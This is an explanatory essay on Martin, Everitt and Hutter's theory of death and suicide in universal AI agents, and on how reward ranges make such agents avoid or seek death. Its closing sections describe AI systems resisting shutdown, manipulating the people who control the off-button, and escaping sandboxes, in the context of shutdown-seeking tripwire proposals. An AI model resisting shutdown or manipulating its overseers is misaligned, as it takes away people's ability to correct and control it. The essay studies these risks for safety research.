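# Jarryd Martin on death, suicide and exploration in universal AI agents

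## Who is Jarryd Martin, and what is a universal agent?

Jarryd Martin is a machine-learning researcher known for two papers on reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The first concerns AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that, with unlimited computing power, could learn any environment a computer program can describe. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) formally defines death for such agents and proves that the range of rewards can determine whether an agent avoids or seeks death. The second, more practical paper, *Count-Based Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (Martin, Narayanan S. and colleagues, 2017), presents a way for learning programs to explore very large environments by counting how often they have encountered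 particular features, instead of how often they have visited each state.

A universal agent is an idealised agent designed to learn any computable environment, and no real computer could run one. AIXI is the standard example. The 2016 paper depends on an oddity in how universal agents assign probabilities, which is hard to follow without some of the theory behind it.

### Research record

Martin did this work at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra, in the group around Marcus Hutter. Hutter had set out the theory behind AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Leike (2016) thanks Martin among his fellow students in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a doctoral thesis written under Hutter. Aslanides (2016) calls Martin a "lab partner" in *AIXIJS*, a master's thesis from the same group. Leike and Aslanides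 both read drafts of the death paper, and a shorter version of it went to the 2016 conference on artificial general intelligence.

The 2017 paper has four authors. The second, listed as Suraj Narayanan S., submitted a master's thesis on the same algorithm under his full surname, Sasikumar. In the thesis, *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning*, Sasikumar (2017) states that he and Martin designed the algorithm together, and that he alone implemented it and built the infrastructure for testing it. Tom Everitt, who supervised the thesis with Hutter, co-authored both of Martin's papers.

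Martin has published his own implementation of MC-AIXI-CTW on GitHub. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, by Veness, Ng and colleagues, presented this algorithm, the first computationally feasible approximation to AIXI. It samples possible futures instead of searching all of them, and it replaces AIXI's vast set of hypotheses with a compact family of predictors that use only recent history. Martin's GitHub profile gives his field as reinforcement learning, mostly AI safety and exploration. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, he also lists bioinformatics and survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event such as a death or a relapse. The datasets he updated there in 2023 are largely of that kind.

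Martin's known views on AI safety are those in the 2016 paper he wrote with Everitt and Hutter. They argue there that people may have to reason about generally intelligent agents without a full specification of how those agents work, and that a theory of the agents' general properties is then indispensable. The slides for their conference talk, *Death & Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016), give the shutdown problem as a reason to study death, since an agent with a goal may have an incentive to resist termination. The three call their own safety idea a "tentative proposal" and say it is naive to expect every agent to behave like the incomputable ones in their theorems. It is unclear how much of this is Martin's own thinking rather than Everitt's or Hutter's.

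### Actions, percepts and histories

At each discrete time step t, the agent chooses an action aₜ and the environment returns a percept eₜ, which consists of an observation oₜ and a real-valued reward rₜ. The history is the alternating sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. In this theory the agent is its policy, and the definition includes no body or hardware. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. Those probabilities may depend on the entire past, but not on the agent's future actions.

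General reinforcement learning, the setting for universal agents, drops two assumptions that are common in ordinary reinforcement learning. As Leike explains, researchers typically assume a Markov decision process, in which the next percept depends only on the last percept and the last action. A board game with every piece in view comes close to that, but poker does not, because a bet made several rounds ago still carries information about hidden cards. Researchers also often assume that the agent can always get back from wherever it ends up, which rules out permanent mistakes, including death.

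### Value

The agent needs a way to compare policies, and a single reward is a poor guide, since a good reward now may cost a great deal later. The theory therefore scores a policy by its value: the expected sum of all future rewards, with a discount that gives each step k a weight γₖ. The weights must have a finite sum, or an endless stream of rewards could add up to infinity. Write h for the history before step t. The value of a policy from that point on is

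V(h) = (1/Γₜ) × (γₜ E[rₜ] + γₜ₊₁ E[rₜ₊₁] + γₜ₊₂ E[rₜ₊₂] + …)

Here E[rₖ] is the expected reward at step k, the sum of the final rewards of all possible percept sequences up to step k, each multiplied by the probability of its sequence. The normaliser Γₜ is the sum of the weights from step t onwards. Dividing by it keeps values on the same scale as rewards, so a guaranteed reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1.

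Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. A policy that earns 1 at the first step and nothing afterwards has a value of 1/2. A policy that earns nothing at the first step and 1 at every later step also has a value of 1/2, because 1/4 + 1/8 + … is 1/2. An agent with these weights has no preference between the two policies.

The full version of the 2016 paper defines Γₜ differently, as the sum of the weights from step 1 up to step t. This has to be a slip. The same page gives a second, step-by-step formula for value:

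V(h aₜ) = (1/Γₜ) × Σ (γₜ rₜ + Γₜ₊₁ V(h aₜ eₜ)) × ν(eₜ | h aₜ)

The sum runs over the possible percepts eₜ, and ν(eₜ | h aₜ) is the probability of each in environment ν. The formula separates the present step from everything after it, which works only if Γₜ = γₜ + Γₜ₊₁. This holds if Γₜ is a sum from t onwards, but not if it is a sum from 1 to t, as printed. With the weights above, the printed definition would give a constant reward of 1 a value of 2 at the first step and 2/3 at the second. The misprint does not affect the theorems, because dividing the discounted rewards of every action at a given step by the same positive number cannot change which action is best.

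### Probabilities that fall short of one

The probabilities of all possible next percepts ordinarily add up to 1. Universal agents use semimeasures, which allow the sum to be less than 1. Formally, a semimeasure ν assigns every finite string of symbols a number between 0 and 1, the probability that the sequence begins with that string. The probabilities of a string's one-symbol extensions must add up to no more than the probability of the string itself.

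Suppose an alphabet has two symbols, 0 and 1, and ν gives the empty string a probability of 1, the string 0 a probability of 0.5 and the string 1 a probability of 0.3. The probabilities for the first symbol add up to 0.8, so 0.2 is missing. Suppose ν also gives 00 a probability of 0.3 and 01 a probability of 0.1. Once a 0 has appeared, the chance of another 0 is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and the chance of a 1 is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, so 0.2 is missing again. On the most literal reading, the missing probability is the chance that the sequence stops. Martin and colleagues used this reading and treated the missing probability as the agent's probability of dying.

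A universal agent uses defective probabilities because it has to consider every hypothesis that a program can express, and some programs stop producing output. For example, a program might print a single 0 and then loop for ever. It supports the string 0 but neither 00 nor 01, so its share of the probability drops out of the total after the first symbol. The theory admits such programs because no algorithm can separate them from the ones that always go on predicting. A program that has run for a billion steps without printing its next symbol may print it one step later or never, and Turing's result on the halting problem rules out a general method for telling which.

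It is possible to repair a semimeasure after the fact. Solomonoff normalisation, named after Ray Solomonoff, who founded the theory of universal prediction, rescales the probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. In the example, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.625 and 0.375. After a first 0, the chances 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.75 and 0.25. The odds between the two symbols stay as they were and only the possibility of stopping disappears. The normalised probability of the string 00 is 0.625 × 0.75, about 0.47, against 0.3 before. A normalised probability is never lower than the original, and the gap widens with every step at which something was missing. (The recipe fails where ν gives every continuation a probability of zero, because nothing is left to rescale.)

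Normalisation has a drawback, though. The semimeasures in this theory are lower semicomputable, which means that a program can approximate each probability from below with better and better estimates, but the remaining error is never known. Normalisation divides by a total that can also only be approximated from below. As the estimate of the total rises, the quotient may fall, so the estimates are no longer guaranteed to rise steadily.

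Martin and colleagues cite Leike and Hutter's proof that two standard ways of writing the value function agree for ordinary probabilities but differ for semimeasures. The formulas above, which follow the version used in the 2016 paper, count a reward if the history lasts until the step when the reward arrives. The other version in effect counts rewards only along histories that never end, so a finite life has no value, however much reward it contains.

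### From a mixture of hypotheses to AIXI

An agent that does not know its environment can consider many candidate environments at once. It gives each candidate ν a positive weight w(ν), which is the agent's prior degree of belief in ν, and the weights add up to at most 1. It predicts the next percept with the weighted average of the candidates' predictions, called the Bayesian mixture and written ξ. After each percept, the agent multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave the percept, then divides by the probability ξ gave it. Candidates that predicted well therefore gain weight relative to the others.

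Aslanides built small worlds that show this happening. In one, the agent searches a ten-by-ten maze for the dispenser, a single tile that gives a reward with probability 0.75. A simplified example has only two tiles, A and B, and the agent starts with a weight of 1/2 on each being the dispenser. It steps on A and gets nothing. The probability of this was 0.25 if A is the dispenser and 1 if B is, so under the mixture it was 0.625. The weight on A therefore falls to 0.125/0.625 = 0.2, and the weight on B rises to 0.8. The expected reward is now 0.15 for staying on A and 0.6 for moving to B.

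If some candidates are semimeasures, the mixture is also missing some probability. Each semimeasure contributes its shortfall in proportion to its weight, so the missing amount changes as the weights change.

These definitions give three agents. Each chooses the policy with the highest value, but they use different probabilities to calculate it. AIμ uses the true environment, μ, so it has nothing to learn. It serves as a benchmark and as a way to study an agent's preferences separately from its mistakes. AIξ uses a mixture, ξ, over a countable list of candidate environments. The agent in the maze is an AIξ with one candidate for each possible position of the dispenser.

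AIXI is the AIξ whose list contains every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Its weights are w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν), the Kolmogorov complexity of ν, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a complexity of 10 bits starts with a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a complexity of 20 bits starts with about one in a million. Aslanides connects this scheme with Epicurus's maxim to keep every hypothesis the evidence allows and Ockham's to prefer the simpler ones. The resulting mixture is called the universal mixture. If the true environment is computable, it is on the list, so AIXI can learn to predict the percepts that follow from its actions.

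AIXI predicts well along its own path, but it does not act well everywhere. It can settle into a routine and never try the action that would have taught it to do better, and Aslanides notes that it explores too little to be optimal even in the long run. It also cannot be built. Leike proved that no finite computation can approximate AIXI itself, although agents that come within any chosen margin of its value are computable in the limit.

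Leike's other negative result is more serious. Kolmogorov complexity, and therefore AIXI's prior, depends on the choice of programming language, and an unlucky or adversarial choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. The announcement for Hutter's November 2025 lecture at the University of Sydney still described AIXI as "parameter-free", which seems generous, since the choice of language can act as a parameter. The objection has little bearing on Martin and colleagues' work, however. Their results on seeking and avoiding death concern AIμ, which has no prior, and all but one of their theorems about AIXI also hold for AIξ.

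## How can an agent without a body represent its own death?

A universal agent is only a policy, so it has no body to damage. Earlier work on mortality instead gave the agent code that could be changed. Orseau and Ring (2011), in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, let an AIXI-like agent rewrite its own code, so it could turn itself into something that no longer pursued its goal. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, let the environment rewrite the code as well. They described a survival agent, which receives a reward of 1 at every step where its original code is intact and 0 otherwise. Death in this setting can be temporary. In one of their environments, a wrong action causes the agent's program to be deleted for one step, and then the environment restores it.

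Martin and colleagues wanted a subjective definition of death, and they looked for it in the agent's probabilities rather than in its code or hardware. In their conference talk, they said they did this because death is difficult to define objectively even for biological organisms, and because they wanted to understand how the agent itself would reason about dying.

### Measure loss

Their definition starts from the probability missing from an environment's predictions. For an environment ν, a history h and an action aₜ, the measure loss is

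L(h aₜ) = 1 − Σ ν(eₜ | h aₜ)

where the sum runs over all possible percepts eₜ. An agent dies at step t if the true environment, μ, produces no percept in reply to its action. The probability of this is μ's measure loss at that step. Martin and colleagues call it semimeasure-death.

The argument for treating semimeasure loss as the probability of death comes from the definition of a policy, which takes a history ending in a percept and returns an action. If no percept arrives, for whatever reason, the policy has no input, so the agent cannot act again and the cycle stops. This definition of death can also represent any pattern of risk over time, because for every sequence of death probabilities there are infinitely many semimeasures with exactly those losses.

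### The death-state and its unwritten zero

A more familiar way to model death is as a trap. In a death-state, the agent receives the same percept forever, whatever it does. The observation in this death-percept doesn't matter, since no action makes any difference by then, but the reward determines how much the agent wants to avoid the trap beforehand. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) uses a similar idea for embodied agents and defines it from the agent's own perspective, where the agent's capacity to act has fallen to zero even though outsiders may be able to repair its parts.

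Under these two definitions, an agent could apparently die in two different ways in the same environment, so Martin and colleagues show in Theorem 5 how to convert semimeasure-death into a death-state. From any environment μ, they construct a second environment, μ′, which gives every ordinary percept the same probability as μ does. They add a death-percept with a reward of 0 and assign it the missing probability. Once the death-percept appears, it follows at every later step with probability 1. The probabilities in μ′ therefore always add up to 1, and the chance of entering the death-state equals the chance of semimeasure-death in μ. They prove that every policy has the same value in both environments.

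The proof splits the expected reward at each future step into two parts. Histories in which the agent is still alive have the same probabilities and rewards in μ′ as in μ. Histories in which it has died have a reward of 0 at that step, so the agent's value in μ′ equals its value in μ.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025) give a small example in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. An agent has two actions. Action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but half the time the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The discount weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. An agent that always chooses action 2 has a 1/2 chance of receiving the first reward, 1/4 the second and 1/8 the third, so the value is 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. Adding a death-state with a reward of 0 leaves this value at 2/3, so the agent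 should choose action 1. If the death-state gave a reward of 1 per step, the value of always choosing action 2 would rise to 4/3, and the agent should choose action 2.

The zero reward for death therefore affects the agent's behaviour, although the semimeasure doesn't specify it. The zero comes from the value function, which adds nothing for percepts that never arrive. Martin and colleagues conclude that an agent can reason effectively about death without any explicit representation of it, let alone one its designers could read. They also take the agreement between the two formalisms as a sign that both capture something general about death. This seems to me weaker evidence than it sounds, since they built in the agreement by setting the death-reward to 0.

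 Any other number breaks it.

The theorem also depends on the choice of value function. The alternative version ignores rewards in lives that end. Under it, always choosing action 2 would be worth 0 in the original environment, because the agent is certain to die eventually, but 2/3 in the environment with a death-state. Leike proved that an agent using the alternative version can collect an arbitrarily small fraction of the reward that another policy would.

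Ordinary reinforcement learning also uses this zero implicitly. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on learning to drive, gives the usual rule for Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action in each state. After a normal step, the training target is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. After a collision that ends the episode, the target is the reward alone, so everything after the crash counts as 0.

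### What a survivor comes to believe

AIμ knows its true chance of dying, but AIXI has to estimate it. The estimate is the measure loss of its mixture.

Martin and colleagues call an environment safe if it has no measure loss on any history, and risky otherwise. If the true environment is safe and computable, AIXI's estimated chance of death goes to 0 with probability 1 (Theorem 9), because the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones along the path the agent takes. The true probabilities add up to 1, so the sum of the mixture's probabilities must approach 1 too.

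Risky environments give a stranger result. Normalising a risky environment μ produces a safe twin, with the same odds between percepts but no chance of stopping. Each time the agent survives a step, Bayes' rule changes its odds on μ against the twin as follows:

new odds = old odds × (1 − L(h aₜ))

The odds can therefore never rise, and they fall whenever the agent survives a step that carried some risk. This is Theorem 10.

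Suppose an agent gives a prior weight of 0.9 to a world with a 10% chance of death at every step, and 0.1 to an otherwise identical world with no chance of death. Suppose also that the risky world is the true one.

| Steps survived | Chance of surviving this long | Belief in the risky world | Estimated chance of death at the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 9% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.76 | 7.6% |
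| 20 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 5.2% |
| 50 | 0.005 | 0.04 | 0.4% |

The true chance of death stays at 10% throughout. Martin and colleagues attribute the growing error to an observation selection effect, a bias that arises when only some outcomes leave an observer to record them. Only the agent's death would be evidence for the risky world over its twin, and the agent cannot learn from its own death.

The agent's reasoning is sound, however. Imagine 1,000 such agents, 900 in risky worlds and 100 in safe ones, in line with the prior. After 50 steps, about five of the 900 are still alive, along with all 100 in safe worlds. Roughly 4% of the survivors are therefore in risky worlds, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to its own world being risky. The belief is mistaken only for the few survivors whose worlds are risky.

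Theorem 10 is also narrower than the claim in the paper's abstract that "the agent's posterior belief that it will survive increases over time". The theorem compares a risky environment only with its twin. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.8 to a safe world that always sends the percept 0. It gives 0.1 to a risky world that sends 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends, and 0.1 to that world's twin, which always sends 1. If the agent then sees a 1, it rules out the first world, and its belief in the risky world rises from 0.1 to 0.47. The odds of the risky world against its twin have fallen, as the theorem requires, but the agent's estimated chance of death has risen from 1% to 4.7%.

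### Surviving for ever

Theorem 11 shows that if the true environment is risky and computable, AIXI's estimated chance of death along its path goes to 0 over time. The proof uses a standard bound on the mixture's errors in predicting a computable environment. The expected squared differences between the mixture's predictions and the safe twin's add up, over all time, to at most ln 2 × K, where K is the twin's Kolmogorov complexity. The true environment never gives a history a higher probability than the twin does, so the bound still holds when the expectation uses the true probabilities. Because the total is finite, the differences must shrink to 0, so the mixture's predicted probabilities approach a sum of 1, leaving none for death.

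Martin and colleagues limit this theorem to AIXI because the bound uses AIXI's prior. The restriction looks unnecessary, since any mixture that gives the twin a positive weight w has a similar bound, ln(1/w), and the agent in the table shows the same decline without AIXI's prior.

The theorem's claim to hold "with μ-probability 1" raises a more serious difficulty. If the risk of death is a constant 10% at each step, the chance of surviving t steps is 0.9 to the power t, which goes to 0 as t grows. Endless survival therefore has probability 0, so the theorem is best read as saying that if the agent keeps surviving, its estimate goes to 0.

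An agent can have a positive probability of surviving forever if its risk of death shrinks fast enough. With risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, that probability is 1/2. But then the true risk also goes to 0, so AIXI's estimate is correct in the limit. The falsely confident agents are therefore those that have been lucky for a finite time, such as the one in about 200 that reaches step 50 in the table.

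Even an agent that is certain of surviving need not think itself immortal. Martin and colleagues illustrate this with a cliff. One action is always safe and returns a percept. The other is a jump, which kills the agent with certainty. Suppose that rewards are non-negative, that the agent gives a weight of 0.9 to this world and 0.1 to one in which jumping is harmless, and that jumping promises no extra reward. The agent never jumps. Both worlds predict the same percepts for an agent that stays put, so its belief that jumping would kill it is still 0.9 after a million steps. It expects to live for ever, but only because it expects never to jump. (Normalisation cannot supply the harmless world here, since a certain death leaves no probability to rescale. Someone has to specify what a surviving jumper would see.)

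An agent that insists on testing such beliefs runs a different risk. Catt (2022) shows in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent whose behaviour becomes optimal in the long run across a whole class of environments will eventually end up incapacitated, so that "essentially it will die". This death results from exploration and does not require any missing probability.

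### Death or ignorance?

All of this assumes that missing probability is a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter call this the mainstream view, but they know of no strong argument that the two tend to coincide. Their doubt carries some weight because Hutter co-wrote the 2016 paper. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post introducing the newer paper, Wyeth says that the death interpretation isn't sufficiently justified.

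Measure loss may not correspond to death. A program that gets stuck in a loop and stops producing output causes measure loss even if the agent is in no danger. And a program that accurately models a robot's destruction might keep printing blank observations forever. An agent that believed this program would predict the destruction of its robot body without any measure loss.

Wyeth and Hutter propose treating the missing probability as ignorance about the future, because some hypotheses in the mixture have stopped making predictions. A semimeasure then represents the set of all ordinary probability distributions that give every event at least the probability the semimeasure gives it, so the missing probability can go to any continuation of the history. They value a policy with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities are not additive. For these semimeasures, the integral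 equals the lowest expected utility under any distribution in the set, so the agent chooses the policy for which this minimum is highest.

Suppose a semimeasure gives the first symbol a 0.5 probability of being 0 and a 0.3 probability of being 1, with 0.2 missing, and that a 0 is worth 1 and a 1 is worth 0.4. The Choquet integral assigns all the missing probability to the worse symbol, the 1, which gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. If the missing probability is instead a chance of death, worth 0, the expected value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62. Normalising the probabilities so that they sum to 1 gives 0.62 / 0.8 = 0.775.

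The difference often disappears in reinforcement learning. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals the usual value function if no reward is negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation then gives a reward of 0 at every step, as death does, so we cannot tell from the agent's choices which interpretation is right. But in their example with a safe action that gives a reward of 1 and a risky action that gives 2, a reward of 0 is impossible, and the worst continuation gives 1 per step. This raises the value of always taking the risky action from 2/3 to 4/3, so the agent now prefers it to the safe policy, which has a value of 1.

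A defender of the death reading can reply that each hypothesis literally describes a process that may end. Wyeth and Hutter show that this is mathematically sound, because every semimeasure of the relevant kind corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over the combined set of finite and infinite histories. Under that measure, the probability that a history ends at a given point equals the probability missing from the semimeasure at that point. They trace the idea to a passage on finite sequences in Hutter, Quarel and Catt's textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

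The reply works well for AIμ. If the true environment can end, its measure loss is by definition the probability that it does. The reply is less convincing for AIXI, whose missing probability includes the contribution of programs that merely stop producing output. Theorem 11 still holds if we read the missing probability as ignorance, but it is less surprising, because it then means that an agent that keeps receiving percepts stops expecting its hypotheses to run out of predictions.

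Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge that their proposal has a gap too, since ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst. They suggest that a well-founded form of normalisation might be a better answer. The Choquet integral has a technical advantage, because a program can approximate the resulting values from below under conditions where the death reading does not guarantee this. They caution that this does not directly make AIXI easier to approximate.

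The two interpretations differ most when rewards are negative. If rewards range from −1 to 0, death has a value of 0, the best possible outcome, so an agent that uses the death interpretation will seek it. The Choquet integral instead assigns the missing future a reward of −1 at every step, the worst possible outcome.

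## Why would changing the reward range make an agent seek death, and could that make AI safer?

An agent that uses semimeasures values death at 0, so it avoids death if it expects life to be worth more than 0 and seeks death if it expects life to be worth less. Martin and colleagues prove this for AIμ, which knows the true environment, so any change in its attitude to death must come from the rewards, not from mistaken beliefs.

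### From avoiding death to seeking it

Lemma 6 gives the value of certain death. Suppose that after history h the action a′ leads to full measure loss, so L(h a′) = 1. The probabilities of all possible next percepts then add up to 0, and since none of them can be negative, each must be 0. The value formula multiplies every present and future reward by one of these probabilities:

V(h a′) = (1/Γₜ) × Σ (γₜ rₜ + Γₜ₊₁ V(h a′ eₜ)) × 0 = 0

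The rewards drop out of the calculation, so certain death is worth 0 whatever range they lie in.

Theorem 7 applies this to bounded rewards that are never negative. Martin and colleagues assume that the agent always has at least one action, ā, with a value other than 0. Since rewards are never negative, that value must be positive, so V(h ā) > 0 = V(h a′). AIμ chooses the action with the highest value, so it never chooses a′. The assumption excludes cases where every action is worth 0 and the agent has no reason to prefer living to dying.

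By Theorem 8, if all rewards are negative, AIμ takes a suicidal action whenever it has one. The paper calls an action suicidal if it leads to certain, immediate death. Such an action is worth exactly 0. Any other action leaves some chance of further percepts, each with a negative reward, so it is worth less than 0.

The paper introduces Theorem 8 as a result about non-positive rewards, but the proof needs strictly negative ones. In the paper's example range of −1 to 0, a safe action might bring a reward of 0 at every step. Living would then be worth 0, the same as death, and AIμ could choose either.

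### A charge for staying alive

The theorems deal only with certain death, but the definition of value also shows what happens when death is merely possible. Adding a constant c to every reward changes the value of a policy by c × S, where

S = (1/Γₜ) × (γₜ pₜ + γₜ₊₁ pₜ₊₁ + γₜ₊₂ pₜ₊₂ + …)

and pₖ is the probability that the agent is still receiving percepts at step k. S is the share of the discounted future that the agent expects to live through. In a safe environment S is 1 for every policy, so all values move by the same amount and their order stays the same. In a risky environment S is lower for more dangerous policies. A positive constant then acts as a payment for each step of life, and a negative constant acts as a charge.

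Multiplying every reward by the same positive number has no such effect, because 0 stays at 0 and the order of the values doesn't change. The paper's abstract says that behaviour can change under "positive linear transformations" of the reward. That term covers both multiplying rewards and shifting them, but only shifting them can change the behaviour.

In Wyeth and Hutter's "perilous" environment, action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but carries a 50% risk of death. With the same discount weights as before, S is 1 for an agent that always chooses action 1 and 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3 for an agent that always chooses action 2. Subtracting 3 from every reward therefore lowers the value of the safe policy by 3 but that of the risky policy by only 1.

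| How the agent treats the missing probability | Rewards | Always action 1 | Always action 2 | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death, worth 0 | Original | 1 | 2/3 | Action 1 |
| Death, worth 0 | Lowered by 3 | −2 | −1/3 | Action 2 |
| Death-state whose reward also falls by 3 | Lowered by 3 | −2 | −7/3 | Action 1 |
| Ignorance (Choquet integral) | Original | 1 | 4/3 | Action 2 |
| Ignorance (Choquet integral) | Lowered by 3 | −2 | −5/3 | Action 2 |

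Wyeth and Hutter consider only the original rewards, but the values for the lowered rewards follow from the definitions. If death stays fixed at 0, lowering the other rewards by 3 makes the agent switch to the risky action. If the designers instead add an explicit death-state and lower its reward from 0 to −3 along with the others, the agent ranks the actions as it did originally. The Choquet integral fills the missing future with the worst possible rewards, which also fall by 3, so the agent prefers action 2 both before and after the shift.

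The agent can switch to the risky policy even when both rewards are positive. After subtracting c, the safe policy is worth 1 − c and the risky one (2 − c)/3, which are equal at c = 1/2. Subtracting 0.75 leaves rewards of 0.25 and 1.25, so the safe policy is worth 0.25 and the risky one about 0.42. The agent will keep choosing action 2 until it dies. This is consistent with Theorem 7, since no single choice of action 2 is certain to kill it, but positive rewards alone do not make an agent cautious. Martin and colleagues write that the reward range in a sense sets the strength of a universal agent's drive for self-preservation. In this example, that drive weakens gradually as c increases.

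Neither theorem applies directly to AIXI, which never regards death as certain because some of its hypotheses always predict another percept. Negative rewards can still make a learning agent seek death. Suppose that every reward is −1 and the agent at the cliff gives a weight of only 0.1 to the world where jumping is harmless. It values staying put at −1 and jumping at 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1, so it jumps. If it survives, it learns that jumping is harmless and has to look for another way to die.

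Martin and colleagues call the dependence on reward range surprising, because shifting the rewards makes no difference in the standard setting. But ordinary reinforcement learning is just as sensitive when an episode can end early and the learning rule counts everything afterwards as 0. For example, a driving program might receive −1 at every step and −10 for a crash, with each step counting 99% as much as the one before. Driving forever would give a total reward of −100, so crashing at once is the better policy.

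### An agent as its own tripwire

An AI system with almost any goal has some reason to stay switched on, since it can do little towards the goal once it is off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite such incentives to resist. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, defines the narrower engineering problem of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

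Thornley proves that the obvious solution, an agent that doesn't care when it shuts down, is hard to maintain. Suppose an agent may have a short or long life and discover between 0 and 5 facts in either. Among lives of the same length, it prefers those with more facts. If its preferences are consistent and it can compare any two lives, it can be indifferent in at most 6 of the 36 pairings of a short life with a long one. In at least 30, it has a reason to hasten or delay shutdown.

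Researchers disagree about how much danger this poses. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that existing formal and informal presentations of the problem need substantial further assumptions and evidence to support fears of an existential risk.

Martin and colleagues suggest deliberately making an agent prefer shutdown, as a kind of tripwire, a mechanism that stops an AI system once it reaches a dangerous level of capability. Existing tripwires require designers to specify a condition that the system must not violate, and they doubt that any such condition could withstand a sufficiently intelligent agent. They suggest that an agent that seeks death needs no explicit condition, because it will destroy itself once it is competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself towards superintelligence. They also warn that a suicidal agent "will pose a safety risk in itself", and that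 giving it a relatively safe way to end itself is a significant design challenge.

Their theorems support only part of this proposal. In Theorem 8 the agent already has a way to die and takes it immediately, whereas a useful tripwire requires an agent that can't die yet. If no policy gives the agent any chance of dying, the formula for S gives 1 for every policy, so an agent with negative rewards does its job exactly as it would with rewards between 0 and 1. Its behaviour changes once it sees a way to die or to gain the ability to die.

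Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, add a link between capability and shutdown. They propose an AI whose only final goal is to be shut down, with barriers in its way that people remove in return for completed tasks. If people are worried about hacking, for example, they could keep the shutdown button in a safe that the AI can open on its own only by breaking the codes. The AI would have to earn access by working until it learned to hack, at which point it could open the safe and switch itself off.

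Goldstein and Robinson see two further advantages in shutdown as a goal. It is easier to define than a goal such as human flourishing, and could be defined, for instance, as computing use below some threshold. An AI can also finish it. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips might never stop checking that it had made enough, but an AI that has shut down can't take any further precautions.

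Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, proposes making shutdown an AI's primary goal and a useful task its secondary one. An AI that can't shut itself down does best by working on the task. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, restricted environments that separate it from the outside world. The inner sandbox is weak enough that any worrying capability would let the AI escape it. The shutdown button is just outside the inner sandbox, within an outer sandbox that is as strong as possible.

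Conitzer also sets out what a proof of safety would have to assume:

- For every dangerous level of capability, some lower level is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers test a system between those two levels before they try anything stronger.
- That system immediately escapes and presses the button.
- The developers then stop building stronger systems.

If all four hold, nobody creates a dangerous system, because the shutdown of an earlier one will have warned developers. But the first assumption requires much of the work that Martin and colleagues hoped to avoid. Designers no longer have to specify a forbidden condition, but they do have to foresee every dangerous capability and make sure that it lets the agent shut itself down. The last assumption depends on people's restraint, and Conitzer worries that developers would respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox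 and trying again.

### Objections and replies

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, considers agents that seek shutdown "unlikely to be of much use", and cites Martin and colleagues and Goldstein and Robinson for the opposing view. Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, similarly consider the agent in Theorem 8 fairly safe but not very useful. The barriers are meant to solve this problem, although an AI behind them might spend its time looking for a way out. Conitzer replies that designers should be able to set things up so that the AI's best option is to give up after a short search and get on with its task.

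An AI that works well for years and then finds a way to shut itself down could also be a problem, because people might have come to depend on it. Conitzer therefore recommends exits that a system finds either at once or never. Thornley's own proposal avoids the desire for shutdown by training agents to have preferences between lives of the same length but none between lives of different lengths, however good or bad those lives are. The result about the 36 pairings assumes that an agent can compare any two lives, and this proposal drops that assumption.

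An AI that can't reach the button might manipulate the people who can. Goldstein and Robinson attribute this objection to Soares and colleagues, who preferred an agent indifferent to the button. Goldstein and Robinson answer that manipulation would only mean the designers had built the barriers badly, and that the resulting shutdown would give the designers a safe chance to try again. Designers could also discourage misbehaviour, for example by responding with a slow shutdown that leaves the AI running with too little computing power to speed up the process.

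This is a good answer if the misbehaviour is a nuisance, as in Goldstein and Robinson's example of an AI that should draw cute animals but produces disturbing pictures instead. The answer is much less reassuring if the AI can cause serious harm, because the harm comes before the shutdown. People can normally deter an AI that makes threats by preparing to shut it down, but here that would help the AI achieve its goal. Conitzer would treat the ability to manipulate people as a dangerous capability and give an AI that has it an easier way to get shut down, such as solving puzzles about what other people are thinking. He concedes that designers may misjudge which capabilities need this safeguard.

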